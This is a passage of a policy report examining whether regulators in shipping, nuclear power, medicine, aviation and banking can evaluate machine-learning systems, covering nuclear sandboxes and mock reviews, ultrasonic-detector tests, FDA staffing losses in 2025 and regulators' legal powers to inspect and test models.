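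ClassNK has already applied a method of this kind to a planner from Japan Marine Science. According to Sea and Job's *ClassNK awards first technology qualification statement to Japan Marine Science*, ClassNK assessed what was new about the software, examined its risks and tested it in simulation before stating that its core functions met the requirements. The developers intended the planner for a container ship and a remote-island ferry, and the project's only current ferry is the Olympia Dream Seto. This review is better evidence of ClassNK's competence than a set of guidelines, though it is unclear from the notice whether any part of the planner was built with machine learning.

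### The shipowner pays the society

Shipowners, builders and manufacturers pay the classification societies that check their work. An owner who finds one society too strict can move to another, so every society has a commercial reason to be lenient. French courts held one society, RINA, partly responsible for the pollution after the tanker Erika, which it had certified, broke up off Brittany in 1999.

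Societies may also help to develop what they later inspect. *MEGURI2040においてNKが実施した審査・検査の概要*, by the ClassNK researcher 山田 (Yamada), lists the society's roles in the Japanese project as drawing up technical requirements, establishing evaluation methods and checking that the ships conform. The Nippon Foundation funded both the trial ships and the work to assess their safety. A society that has spent years helping a project succeed may find it harder to fail the ship at the end, although none of this shows that anyone lowered a standard, and somebody had to develop the methods.

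Classification societies also have reasons to be strict. Insurers and port inspectors lose confidence in a society whose ships keep failing, and a flag state can withdraw its authorisation. The societies asked for a more demanding record of software versions than IMO adopted. Commercial interest may also partly explain that request, since owners pay the societies for every additional survey.

The main argument for relying on classification societies is that most flag states could not do the work themselves. Some of the largest ship registries belong to small countries with few engineers, while a major society employs thousands of people and works on ships from many countries. Even Japan, which has a large shipbuilding industry and its own inspectors, drew on ClassNK's work for its inspection method, according to Midorikawa. A small flag state would have to rely on its society for much more.

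That is a good reason to use the societies' engineers, but not to accept their conclusions unchecked. Their long experience is mostly with hulls, engines and conventional control systems, and knowing how steel fails does not help a surveyor find a gap in training data. A flag state that cannot assess a learned detector may also be unable to judge whether its classification society is competent to do so.

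## Nuclear power: gap studies and trial reviews

No nuclear regulator appears to have approved or refused a modern learned model that performs a safety function in a power plant. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reports in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) that AI has only limited use in working nuclear installations, particularly for safety-related functions. Regulators have instead searched their rules for gaps and practised on applications that nobody had formally submitted. They came closest to such a decision in 2000, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted an instrument-checking method that can use learned models.

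### Three uses in a nuclear plant

A model performs a safety function if the plant relies on it to prevent or limit an accident, for example by deciding when to shut down the reactor. The regulator would have to judge such a model as part of the plant's safety design.

Other models support engineers. They may mark possible cracks in an ultrasonic scan of a weld or flag signs that a pump is wearing out. A person decides what to do, but an operator who trusts a model that missed a crack may leave the cracked weld in service.

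Most of the remaining uses are office work, such as searching documents and drafting applications, which needs no approval. Many talks at the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* have been about this kind of use, but it isn't always harmless. A 2025 talk covered using AI in "50.59" work, the process by which a US plant decides whether it can make a change without asking the NRC first. If the AI led staff to wrongly conclude that they didn't need to ask, the NRC might not review the change.

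### The decision of 2000

Nuclear plants often measure the same thing with several instruments, and technicians recalibrate each one at fixed intervals. Online monitoring compares an instrument's readings with the value that other measurements imply, so technicians can concentrate on the instruments that have drifted. In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, asked the NRC to accept this as a reason for recalibrating less often. In 2000 the agency's staff accepted the general concept but set further requirements for plants to meet before relying on it.

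A sensor's expected value can come from a neural network, a physical model or a simple average, according to PNNL's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*. *Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff's Review of EPRI Topical Report* (Olshan, 2000) records that EPRI also gave the NRC a presentation on MSET, which estimates each reading from stored examples of normal operation. MSET is a learning system, so NRC reviewers were dealing with such methods 18 years before the FDA authorised IDx-DR. But they accepted a concept and did not have to decide whether a particular trained model was good enough for a particular plant.

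Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025), a company document on the NRC's website, gives an example in which a learned model works better than averaging. Four transmitters measured the water level in a steam generator, and one began to drift towards the average of the four. Comparing it with the average therefore made it look more accurate. The learned model kept predicting what the transmitter should have shown, and the growing difference between the prediction and the actual reading revealed the fault.

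Westinghouse chose this example, and it also tested averages that correct for each instrument's usual offset. These averages are much easier for a reviewer to check than the learned model. It is hard to tell whether the model performed better, because the company removed much of the comparison from the public version of the document. There is no sign yet of an NRC decision on it.

### The gaps in the US rules

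In June 2023 the NRC began a study of whether its rules could accommodate AI. A contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. The report, published in October 2024, identified potential gaps in 71 of the guides.

*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), an NRC presentation, lists eight categories of gap. Some guides imply that a person will do a task that AI might take over. Some describe test programmes for new plants that could leave out an AI component. Others cover the conditions in which people can work safely, which may need rethinking if a plant runs itself. The other categories are special computations, periodic testing and monitoring, software for critical applications, radiation safety, and a miscellaneous group that includes training.

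The contractor recommended new guidance on data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design, and tests of computations and predictions. It also suggested studying other agencies' work and running a pilot with a technology the industry was likely to use.

The NRC now describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that may need more guidance. This is plausible as a legal claim, since a rule requiring protection systems to be reliable applies to any technology. But a reviewer also needs to know what evidence would show that a neural network is reliable. Dennis reports that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps.

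An NRC working group considered nine ways to respond and presented its conclusions in September 2025. It preferred new documents, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. It was less keen on writing new regulations, revising the 71 guides one by one, relying on industry standards, or changing nothing. The group recommended that each technical area choose the kind of document that suited it, starting with areas where AI was likely to be used soon, such as online monitoring.

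This is practical because an inspector and a cybersecurity specialist need different instructions, but it could lead different parts of the NRC to ask for different amounts of evidence. The working group acknowledged that without guidance, neither an applicant nor a reviewer can easily tell whether a submission is complete.

The NRC has since done research, but has apparently not published a guide to reviewing learned systems. In slides from May, the NRC (2026) describes a February report on how closely to examine systems that monitor a plant's equipment. The level of scrutiny would depend on how important the equipment is to safety, whether the system describes, diagnoses or predicts, what would happen if it failed, and how proven the technology is. Another NRC report describes how a machine-learning detector for unusual equipment behaviour was built and tested, but sets no regulatory position.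 NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026) records a meeting held to gather information for future research and guidance "as needed". The most visible recent change is that the agency is replacing "AI" with "SI" on its web pages, as NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains. Like the OCC, it is following the executive order on "Super Intelligence".

### A mock submission in the United States

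The NRC has also rehearsed a review with two national laboratories. Argonne wrote a mock submission for a machine-learning safety application, and Sandia evaluated it. The software monitors equipment that purifies liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as a coolant. It compares sensor readings with a physical model calibrated on past data, then ranks the faults that could explain any difference.

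*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) lists the evaluators' questions. They asked how the developers had divided the data between training and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened if a faulty sensor was removed. They also asked how the operator would set the alarm threshold and decide when to recalibrate the model.

A good reviewer should ask these questions, but the exercise did not settle which answers would be acceptable. Vilim and colleagues leave deriving the required accuracy from the model's effect on plant safety to future work. The application was also a fairly easy case, because an engineer can check the physical model against known equations. Since Sandia did the evaluation, it is only indirect evidence of what the NRC's own reviewers could do.

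### The first UK sandbox

ONR/Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes a similar rehearsal from 2023. In this kind of sandbox, companies and regulators discuss how to justify a new technology, without an actual submission. The participants examined two hypothetical applications of AI.

One was an AI system to help decide which parts of a plant to inspect for defects. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, had about a 90% chance of detecting a defect. The AI could act as an adviser that recommends places to inspect, or as a "supervisor", in which case its output alone would be enough reason to skip an inspection.

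The other was a robot handling highly radioactive material inside a glovebox, a sealed container that technicians normally reach into through built-in gloves. A person might operate the robot's arms while the AI prevented collisions, or the AI might do the whole job under remote supervision. The main danger was that an arm would break the container and release radioactive material.

Adelard, a safety consultancy, wrote an outline of the argument that a company would have to make. To show that a system was acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound, the company would need to support three claims:

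- the requirements for the system are sufficiently defined;
- the system meets them at the start;
- the system will continue to meet them.

The last claim is hard to support for the robot, because even a frozen model could face distribution shift as the motors age or if the lighting changes. The participants recommended locking the algorithm, controlling any modifications and monitoring the robot for changes in behaviour. They thought a system that kept learning in use was unlikely to be justifiable for any safety role.

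They also concluded that nobody could yet quantify the reliability of an AI component. Where a component's failure could have serious consequences, they recommended assuming it will fail, by setting its probability of failure to 1.

Suppose a separate device that stops dangerous arm movements fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the company could show that the AI triggered such a movement in only one operation in 100, and that the AI and the device failed independently, it could claim one accident in a million operations. If the AI's probability of failure is set to 1, the company can claim only one accident in 10,000 operations. If that is not safe enough, it has to improve the device or add another barrier.

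The participants' main suggestion for the robot was a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert during a fault. A regulator could then approve the container using ordinary structural engineering, without determining how often the AI would make a mistake.

This solution does not work for the inspection system. If the regulator assumes that the AI is wrong whenever it calls an inspection unnecessary, the plant can use the AI to find extra places to inspect but not to justify fewer inspections. ONR was open to greater reliance on machine learning for less important components, but thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the main safety argument for the most important ones.

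The regulators stressed that these findings were not formal positions. The participants were also discussing hypothetical systems, so they had no trained model to check for faults.

### Shared principles and a second sandbox

The UK findings contributed to *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper that ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published in September 2024. It covers the use of existing engineering principles, the role of people, the design of the whole system, and management of the AI throughout its life. It also sorts applications by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) notes that the paper did not set out specific regulatory steps.

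ONR ran a second sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026, partly to move discussion towards uses with more autonomy and greater consequences. This time the proposals were based on systems that nuclear companies were considering, and included performance targets.

In one proposal, AI would examine X-ray images of welds and flag those with unacceptable defects. A radiographer would review all the flagged images but only a sample of the rest. The target was the current industry standard of detecting 90% of serious defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence.

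The calculation is the same as for the aircraft detector, but a company needs far fewer examples. Since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%, a model that finds all of 29 independent defects meets the target. If it misses one, it has to find 45 out of 46.

Real defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so ONR suggests considering artificial data or data from other applications. The developers had also trained and tested their models only on images with defects, so their tests don't show how often the system would reject a sound weld. That rate determines how much work the system would save.

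A second group of proposals was for nuclear waste. One system would pick out particular items for separate disposal, and a conventional radiation detector would then check them. The current manual process puts no items in the wrong category, whereas the model detected about 80% of the items it was meant to pick out. The detector can catch an item that the model picked out by mistake, but an item the model missed may never reach the detector.

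ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with UK rules. It added that each would still have to meet the safety requirements in its detailed design, and that a separate team would assess any real submission. Having a separate team matters because the sandbox's stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI.

The agency remains cautious about more demanding uses. It cites April 2026 research that found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but also found that many applications were possible when AI was combined with other technologies.

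### Tests of ultrasonic inspection

The NRC has also paid for tests of commercial software. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested a product from TrueFlaw designed to find cracks in ultrasonic scans. Most of the team works at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which has replicas of pipe welds with flaws of known size and position. The team scanned the replicas using the same procedure that produced the software's training data, and a qualified inspector checked every flaw the software reported.

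The software found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies a total of 40. The 95% interval runs from about 81% to 99%, so the test did not establish a detection rate of at least 90%. With three misses, the software would have needed to find 73 of 76 flaws to do that. More than half of the flaws it reported were not real, and an analyst would have to spend time dismissing them.

Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* reports that a later version of the software found every flaw but raised more false alarms. That may be worthwhile in a plant, where missing a crack is much worse than checking a sound weld twice. But software that marked every part of every weld as flawed would also find every flaw, so a regulator has to limit both missed flaws and false alarms.

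Elen and colleagues also trained research networks on scans of a flat steel plate with four saw cuts. One of these networks detected 97% of the flaw samples from a steel pipe containing both cuts and cracks. On another pipe, which had only cracks, a network trained on the same plate detected none of the 128 flaw samples. Its overall accuracy was still 73%, because it correctly labelled all 352 samples without flaws.

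Nobody would submit a network trained on one plate, so this result is weak evidence about commercial products. But it shows that a network can fail completely and still score high accuracy when most of the test samples contain no flaws.

### How far the nuclear tradition helps

Nuclear regulators routinely assume that equipment will fail and ask what would then prevent an accident. They also have a tradition of independent analysis, and the NRC runs its own calculations to check an applicant's. Both habits are useful for assessing machine-learning systems. A regulator that requires strong containment or a conventional backup can safely allow some uses of AI even if it cannot predict the AI's mistakes.

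That is competence in limiting the harm a model can do, not in assessing the model. The difference matters when a company wants to rely on the model itself for safety, for example by skipping plant inspections on the AI's advice. Explanations of the model's output would not be enough to justify that. ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that an international project found such explanations insufficient on their own for uses with serious safety consequences.

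The regulators also rely on few outside experts. The nuclear industry helped pay Adelard to write the mock safety argument in 2023, and Adelard later supported ONR's research on how to regulate machine learning. ONR benefits from their knowledge of the subject, but it may find it harder to get a second opinion.

Of the five tests of competence, nuclear regulators do better on independent testing than on making decisions. The NRC had a commercial inspection model tested on specimens that the laboratory controlled, whereas the FDA's summary for IDx-DR mentions no test by the agency. But no nuclear regulator is known to have decided whether to approve a modern machine-learning safety system, and neither the mock submission nor the sandboxes required anyone to state how much evidence was enough.

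The first real decision could well be about weld inspection, because the industry already tests human inspectors on specimens with known flaws. Elen reports that machine-learning systems are close to passing such tests for one part of the reactor vessel. The regulator could start from the existing pass mark, but it would still have to decide whether specimens chosen to test people would also expose a model's mistakes.

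## How many specialists regulators have

A reviewer has to understand both weld inspection and machine learning to judge whether a set of weld specimens would expose a model's mistakes. People with both skills are hard to find even outside government. The NRC's *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists the limited supply of contractors who know both AI and nuclear regulation as a risk to the agency's study of gaps in its rules.

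The staff totals below include managers and office workers as well as engineers, so they are only a rough guide to how many people could assess a machine-learning model.

| Regulator | Total staff | Identifiable machine-learning specialists |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device centre | 2,260 (2024); unpublished for 2025 | Partial counts of those dismissed in February 2025 |
| FAA | No figure given here | One named adviser (July 2024); number of supporting engineers not stated |
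| NRC | More than 4,000 (2010); over 10% reportedly left in the year from January 2025 | No figure given here |

The table leaves out EASA, the bank supervisors and the maritime administrations, which may publish their own figures. EASA's audits of Daedalean and the ECB's investigations of bank models show that both have some capable reviewers, while Japan's transport ministry relied partly on a classification society. These examples don't show how many such reviewers each regulator has. If several companies apply at once, a regulator with three people who can assess a neural network is much worse off than one with thirty.

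### What the FDA lost in 2025

The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health reviews AI medical devices. In February 2025 the Trump administration began dismissing FDA employees who were on probation, which usually covers a person's first one or two years but can also follow a job change within the agency. *Firing of FDA probationary staff creates widespread uncertainty* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes one of them, Quentin Moore, who reviewed AI and medical software. Moore had worked at the FDA for almost three years, but a promotion had restarted his probation, and the agency dismissed him a week before it ended.

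The FDA's AI specialists were among the easiest staff to dismiss because many of them were new. Device makers help fund reviews through fees, and under the current five-year agreement they pay more in exchange for over 500 extra hires at the device centre, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA had used the agreement to hire experts in AI, cybersecurity and medical software over the previous two years.

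Al-Faruque's sources counted 17 dismissals in the office for radiological devices, which handles most AI products, and 18 in the office that covers eye devices and some others. Radiology Business' *Imaging industry lobbying group criticizes FDA staffing cuts* repeats a report that the agency dismissed 10 of its 40 reviewers of imaging devices, "along with 40 on a team tied to AI research". That wording could mean either that 40 researchers lost their jobs or that the team had 40 members.

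Within about a week, the agency was phoning dismissed employees to reinstate them. Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff* reports that the agency rehired two of the three people it had dismissed from its digital health office, along with some reviewers of AI imaging software. The February figures therefore overstate the lasting damage from that round.

But more people left after a second round of cuts in April, and others retired early or found new jobs. By January 2026 the FDA's workforce was about 21% smaller than in September 2024, a loss of more than 4,400 people, according to government personnel data that MedTech Dive obtained. The data include no separate figure for the device centre.

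The FDA's device centre used to publish its headcount each year but left it out of its 2025 report. The health department would not give MedTech Dive the number, and a freedom of information request had not produced it by July 2026. The FDA's drug and biologics centres did report their losses for the 2025 fiscal year, which were 1,093 and 224 people according to RAPS. The best outside estimate for the device centre comes from ProPublica, which estimated in August 2025 that it had lost about 22% of its staff. ProPublica says its analysis of the wider health department is an undercount because it leaves out people who had received layoff notices but had not yet left.

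The FDA's *FY 2025 MDUFA Financial Report* has a section on full-time equivalents, which measure staff time rather than headcount. In fee negotiations in December 2025, the FDA (2025) acknowledged that the centre had fewer staff than before and told the industry that headcount had peaked in the 2025 fiscal year, which began in October 2024. The peak probably came just before the cuts, so the 2024 figure of 2,260 may be slightly too low as a starting point.

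Replacing these people will be slow. Sean Boyd, who ran one of the centre's offices until April 2025, told MedTech Dive that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training. Someone who joined in spring 2026 might not be fully trained until 2028 or 2029.

### What met deadlines show about quality

Despite the losses, the device centre kept up with its work. The FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025) marks all nine of its listed review targets as "on track", in a year when submissions rose from 20,727 to 21,780. RAPS reports that the centre's director, Michelle Tarver, said staff had managed this "with fewer hands to help". The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* describes the results as preliminary.

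So the centre still had enough people to reach most decisions on time, possibly for reasons other than careless reviewing. Employees told MedTech Dive that they were taking on more work than usual, and the centre gave them an AI tool for routine tasks. It also issued 21 guidance documents, down from 38 the year before, which may have freed some time for reviews, although the administration wanted fewer rules anyway.

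The targets don't cover all the time a company waits for a decision. The centre aims to decide 95% of 510(k) submissions within 90 "FDA days", which exclude time when a submission is on hold while the company answers questions. If reviewers take 60 days to send a list of problems, the company takes 100 days to respond, and the FDA decides 25 days later, the review counts as 85 FDA days, although the company has waited 185 days.

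Companies waited about 156 days on average for 510(k) clearance in the first half of 2026, longer than in 2025, according to an analysis by the investment bank BTIG cited by MedTech Dive. Lawyers also complain that the FDA's letters about problems have become less detailed. The FDA's count does not include the extra time a company spends working out what a vague letter means.

The targets also don't measure how well reviewers examine the evidence. Suppose two reviewers are assessing similar eye tests. One asks which clinics supplied the pictures and finds that the same patients appear in the training and test data. The other accepts the company's assurance that the two sets are separate. Both can meet the deadline, though the second will probably find it easier.

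The FDA's advice shows some signs of inconsistency. Jason Brooke, a lawyer for device companies, told MedTech Dive that one client had discussed with the FDA how to analyse its AI's performance before submitting the product, and that a year later the agency changed its expectations for performance targets. Brooke gives too little detail to tell whether the later advice was better. But a company that designs a study around one target may have to repeat it if the FDA changes the target.

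Another lawyer, Son Nguyen, described new staff taking over reviews midway and taking more cautious positions than their predecessors. Less experienced reviewers may therefore be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Both lawyers represent companies that want their products cleared, and a few cases can't show how common the problem is.

The National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group, says former reviewers told it that the centre had lacked experts in software and performance testing for more than a year, and that reviewers could not meet their deadlines without them. If there was such a shortage, the centre must have met its targets either by giving the remaining experts more work or by completing some reviews without them. The group was arguing for more hiring, and its account is second-hand.

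NCHR suggests judging the programme by recalls, injuries and patients' health as well. Those are better measures of quality, but they take years to collect, and nobody may ever trace a missed case of eye disease back to the software. A second team could check quality sooner by reviewing a sample of finished AI submissions without knowing the first team's conclusions.

The FDA's holds on radiology software submissions are better evidence of skilled reviewing, but they are several years old, so they mostly show what the centre could do with the staff it had then.

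### The FAA's chief adviser

An FAA page last updated in July 2024 lists Trung T. Pham as the agency's Chief Scientific and Technical Advisor for machine learning. This one position covers research on machine learning in aviation and how to evaluate learned components as part of an aircraft's software. Its description ranges from data analysis to neural networks.

The page does not mention a team, so it is unclear how many engineers support the adviser, and Pham may since have left the post. The FAA's audits of Daedalean suggest the agency has other people who can follow this work. An adviser can tell those engineers what to ask, but someone still has to go through each product's datasets and test results.

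Relying on a few senior people is also risky. The director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, which supports reviews of digital products, left around the time of the February 2025 dismissals, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center*. An agency with many trained reviewers can cope with such a loss more easily than one where a single adviser has most of the knowledge.

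### The NRC's recruitment and training plans

The NRC has the most detailed published plan of the three. Its goal is a workforce able to review AI in nuclear plants, and the project plan sets deadlines for building one:

- survey the staff's AI skills by September 2024;
- estimate the coming review work and the skills it will need by March 2025;
- decide by September 2025 whether inspectors and risk analysts need AI training to qualify;
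- write a recruitment strategy by March 2026;
- write a plan for keeping AI staff by March 2027.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* adds that the agency will recruit through internships, fellowships and apprenticeships, and offer its existing staff basic to advanced courses. Training them makes sense because they already know how a plant works and what could go wrong. An inspector with a basic course could ask how a company chose its test data, but might need a specialist to judge the answer.

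*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) notes that the NRC reportedly lost more than 10% of its workforce in the first year of President Trump's second term, but doesn't say how many of those people worked on AI. The plan for keeping AI staff was not due for another year, and that order of deadlines suits an agency that expects most of its people to stay.

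The NRC roughly kept to its timetable for the study of gaps in its rules and for the joint paper with the UK and Canada, but it could have finished both without being able to hire anyone. The plan is good evidence that the NRC knows what it lacks, though it doesn't show whether the agency has since found the specialists it needs.

### What auditors have checked at bank regulators

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, came closest to auditing bank examiners' skills in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of how financial regulators oversee AI. The review's main findings concern guidance and legal powers, and its summary does not assess whether examiners could find a fault in a model.

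The auditors found that the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, gave its staff too little detail on how to judge the management of model risk. This matters most for examiners without a technical background, who may depend on written instructions for questions about a loan model that a specialist could work out alone.

GAO contrasted the credit union regulator with the other banking regulators, which had fuller guidance at the time. Those agencies shortened their guidance in April 2026, so their examiners now need to know more themselves. The bank lobby has also complained about gaps in AI knowledge, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement.

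### Pay, hiring freezes and fees

Regulators compete for these specialists with AI developers and the companies they regulate. The NRC's 2023 plan described a competitive market for AI talent, and the agency admits that it may not have a strong presence in the AI community. Government pay makes recruiting harder. Longstreth and colleagues want Congress to consider raising the NRC's salary caps, and report that several NRC commissioners said in 2026 that it was difficult to compete with private firms for recruits. At the FDA, an anonymous reviewer told MedTech Dive that several divisions had lost all their team leads to industry.

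Hiring freezes have kept out people who were willing to work for less. Boyd had spent more than 30 years at the FDA, mostly in a uniformed public health service, and planned to retire from that service and return to the same job as a civilian. The agency withdrew the job offer during the February 2025 freeze. It has since resumed hiring, and a health department spokesman gave a figure of more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators. On 25 March 2026 the government's jobs site listed 13 FDA vacancies. One advertisement can cover many posts, so the two numbers may be compatible. The department would not say how many of the new staff would go to the device centre.

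Device makers' fees do not guarantee that the FDA can keep its staff. The agency can spend the fees only if Congress gives the device centre enough money and the centre spends enough of its non-fee funds on device work, as MedTech Dive explains. These conditions stop fees from replacing public money, but they also mean that a large enough cut in public funding could prevent the FDA from using fees that companies have already paid. The dismissals in 2025 included people whose salaries came partly from industry.

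The device industry has pressed for more reviewers. In the December 2025 talks, it complained that the centre had fewer people than its fees had paid for. Companies want quick and predictable decisions, but not necessarily harder questions. The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would require the centre to report its staff numbers by office twice a year, but it drops specific hiring targets.

Since 1990 Congress has required the NRC to recover most of its budget, with some exceptions, through fees on the companies it oversees. Fees work well enough when a company applies for a licence and pays for the review. They are less suited to training people for AI applications that nobody has submitted yet, because there is no applicant to charge. Longstreth and colleagues recommend that any new training programmes for the NRC's future staff should not depend on fees.

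### Too few specialists, or specialists in the wrong place

A regulator can employ enough specialists and still approve a model that none of them has examined. For example, the FDA's device centre runs an AI research programme, one of 20 in its laboratories, but separate offices review products by medical field. If a heart monitor or an insulin app contains a machine-learning model, its reviewer has to recognise that a specialist is needed, find one and get their help before the deadline.

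When specialists are already scarce, staff cuts can lead regulators to assign work to people who lack the expertise for it. Scott Whitaker, who heads the device makers' association AdvaMed, warned in February 2025 that the FDA would have to move "non-experts" onto AI reviews, and predicted that decisions would become slower and possibly overcautious. The centre's targets don't separate AI products from other products, so they can't show whether AI reviews slowed down. Nguyen's account that new reviewers were more cautious fits the prediction, but he did not say that they lacked expertise in AI.

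Losing support staff can also keep specialists from their work. Rhonda Mecl, a former deputy director of the FDA's device inspectorate, told MedTech Dive that between February and April 2025, investigators needed approval for each trip. Some came home to thousands of dollars in credit card bills because nobody was left to process their expenses. The agency has since lifted the travel restrictions.

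Staff totals cannot distinguish between these two problems, and the office-by-office figures in the FDA's draft agreement would help only a little. It would be more useful to know, for each submission with a machine-learning model, whether a specialist took part in the review and whether they could delay approval.

The NRC's project plan describes two options for getting specialists to the right reviews. One is a central group of experts that supports AI reviews across the agency. The other is a network with contacts in every office, open to staff who are "active in or interested in" AI. A central group would probably know more about models, but staff in other offices would have to recognise when they needed its help. The network's members would be closer to the submissions, but an interest in AI doesn't qualify someone to assess a neural network. Either option could improve reviews long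 before the NRC finished training new people, if it already employs some who can do the work.

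## What regulators can demand, inspect and test

Even a specialist assigned to the right review may be unable to do much if the agency cannot get the evidence. Suppose a reviewer suspects that an eye test works badly on patients with cloudy lenses. The company's report may give only overall accuracy, so the reviewer first has to demand the detailed results. The reviewer also needs the training data to check whether it included such patients, and a working copy of the model to try it on new pictures. If the suspicion is right and clinics already use the test, the regulator has to be able to stop them. Regulators therefore need four separate powers: to demand documents, to obtain the model and its data, to run their own tests, and to stop use.

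### The law in five sectors

The FDA has strong powers to demand documents. *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the agency's manual for its inspectors, explains that a company must hand over any records the FDA could inspect, and that the agency can ask for them before a visit or instead of one. The FDA can inspect design records once the company has made the device or filed a submission for it.

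The FDA's power to obtain the product itself is more limited. Federal law lets it require samples of a device and its components, but only in applications for premarket approval. Most makers of AI devices use 510(k) clearance instead, so this power doesn't reach them. The FDA can still ask those companies for whatever it needs to judge equivalence, and refuse clearance if they don't supply it. That probably gets it most of what a right to samples would.

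The FAA has the broadest testing power of the US regulators. eCFR's *Inspection and tests* requires an applicant to allow any inspection, and any flight or ground test, that the agency needs to determine compliance. The U.S. Code (2019) requires the FAA to make the tests it considers necessary for safety "or require the applicant to make" them. A related rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, has the applicant make all the flight tests that the FAA finds necessary. For companies that hold or want a production certificate, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections and tests* lets the FAA inspect their suppliers' sites as well. After approval, the FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate, but the U.S. Code (2009) gives the holder a chance to answer first, except in an emergency.

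The table compares these powers with those in the other sectors. CFR is the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the US agencies' rules. The ECB's powers come from the regulation that made it a bank supervisor in 2013 (the SSM Regulation) and from the EU's Capital Requirements Directive (CRD). SOLAS is the main safety treaty for ships, and the MASS Code is the IMO's new code for autonomous ships.

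| Regulator | Demand documents | Obtain the model and data | Run its own tests | Stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: FDA | Records on request, Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act § 704(a)(4) | Samples of the riskiest devices, 21 U.S. Code § 360e(c); further information for 510(k), 21 CFR 807.87 | Tests on those samples, same section | Recall order, Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act § 518(e); withdrawal of approval, 21 U.S. Code § 360e(e) |
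| Aviation: FAA | Any necessary inspection, 14 CFR 21.33 | Same rule; at suppliers, 14 CFR 21.140 | Any necessary flight or ground test, 14 CFR 21.33 | Suspension or revocation, 49 U.S. Code § 44709 |
| Banking: OCC | Thorough examination of the bank, Federal Reserve Act § 21 | Same section; at suppliers, Bank Service Company Act § 7(c) | No separate rule; part of examination | Cease-and-desist order, Federal Deposit Insurance Act § 8(b) |
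| Banking: ECB | Information from banks and their suppliers, SSM Regulation art. 10 | Investigations and on-site inspections, arts. 11–12 | Common test portfolios, CRD art. 78 | Withdrawal of permission for a capital model, CRD art. 101 |
| Shipping: flag state | Verification plan for approval, MASS Code | Auditable data sources, MASS Code | Surveys by the state or a society, SOLAS ch. I, reg. 6 | Withdrawal of certificate, same regulation |
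| Nuclear: NRC | Written answers under oath, 10 CFR 50.54(f) | Inspection of records and premises, 10 CFR 50.70 | Its own studies, Atomic Energy Act § 161(c) | Orders to change, suspend or revoke a licence, 10 CFR 2.202 |

All of these regulators can get documents and stop use, but they differ more in the two middle powers, which matter most for a learning system. Legislators wrote nearly all of these provisions before anyone submitted a neural network, so a company could dispute whether training data count as a record or a model counts as a component. Regulators that approve products beforehand can usually win that dispute by withholding approval. Flag states are in the weakest position because the MASS Code is voluntary and their authority is over the ship and its owner, who may not have the data.

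Even where the law is broad, an agency's own procedures can limit what its inspectors report. The FDA tells its inspectors not to list observations about whether a design is adequate, safe or effective, so they may write up only a company's procedures and whether it follows them. An inspector who found the same patients in the training and test data could cite the company for breaking its own data rules, but not for selling a poor eye test. Inspectors do check whether a company has considered if a product change needs a new submission, which could catch an undeclared retraining. They can also ask the device centre for help with software.

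The same manual discourages routine sample collection. It lists laboratory methods for sterility, microbes, toxins and faulty packaging, but none for software.

### Which powers regulators have used

Regulators have repeatedly used their power to demand and inspect documents about machine-learning systems. The FDA put a series of radiology submissions on hold until the companies answered its questions, and the FAA and EASA audited Daedalean's development work in Zurich.

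Bank supervisors have also ordered corrections. GAO reported in May 2025 that the OCC had issued 17 "matters requiring attention", formal findings that a bank has to fix, about AI since fiscal year 2020. GAO uses a broad definition of AI and doesn't describe the 17 findings, so some may not have involved machine learning. The OCC also reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. It issued no such findings from that review, but noted that some banks had rated their machine-learning models as low risk, which meant fewer checks.

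In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer law, penalized a large bank because its automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts.

The FDA's strongest power is to order a recall, and it has never used this power on an AI device. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) reports that the FDA has ordered four recalls since Congress gave it the power in 1990. The products were a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. The last order was in 1992, three years before the FDA approved its first AI device.

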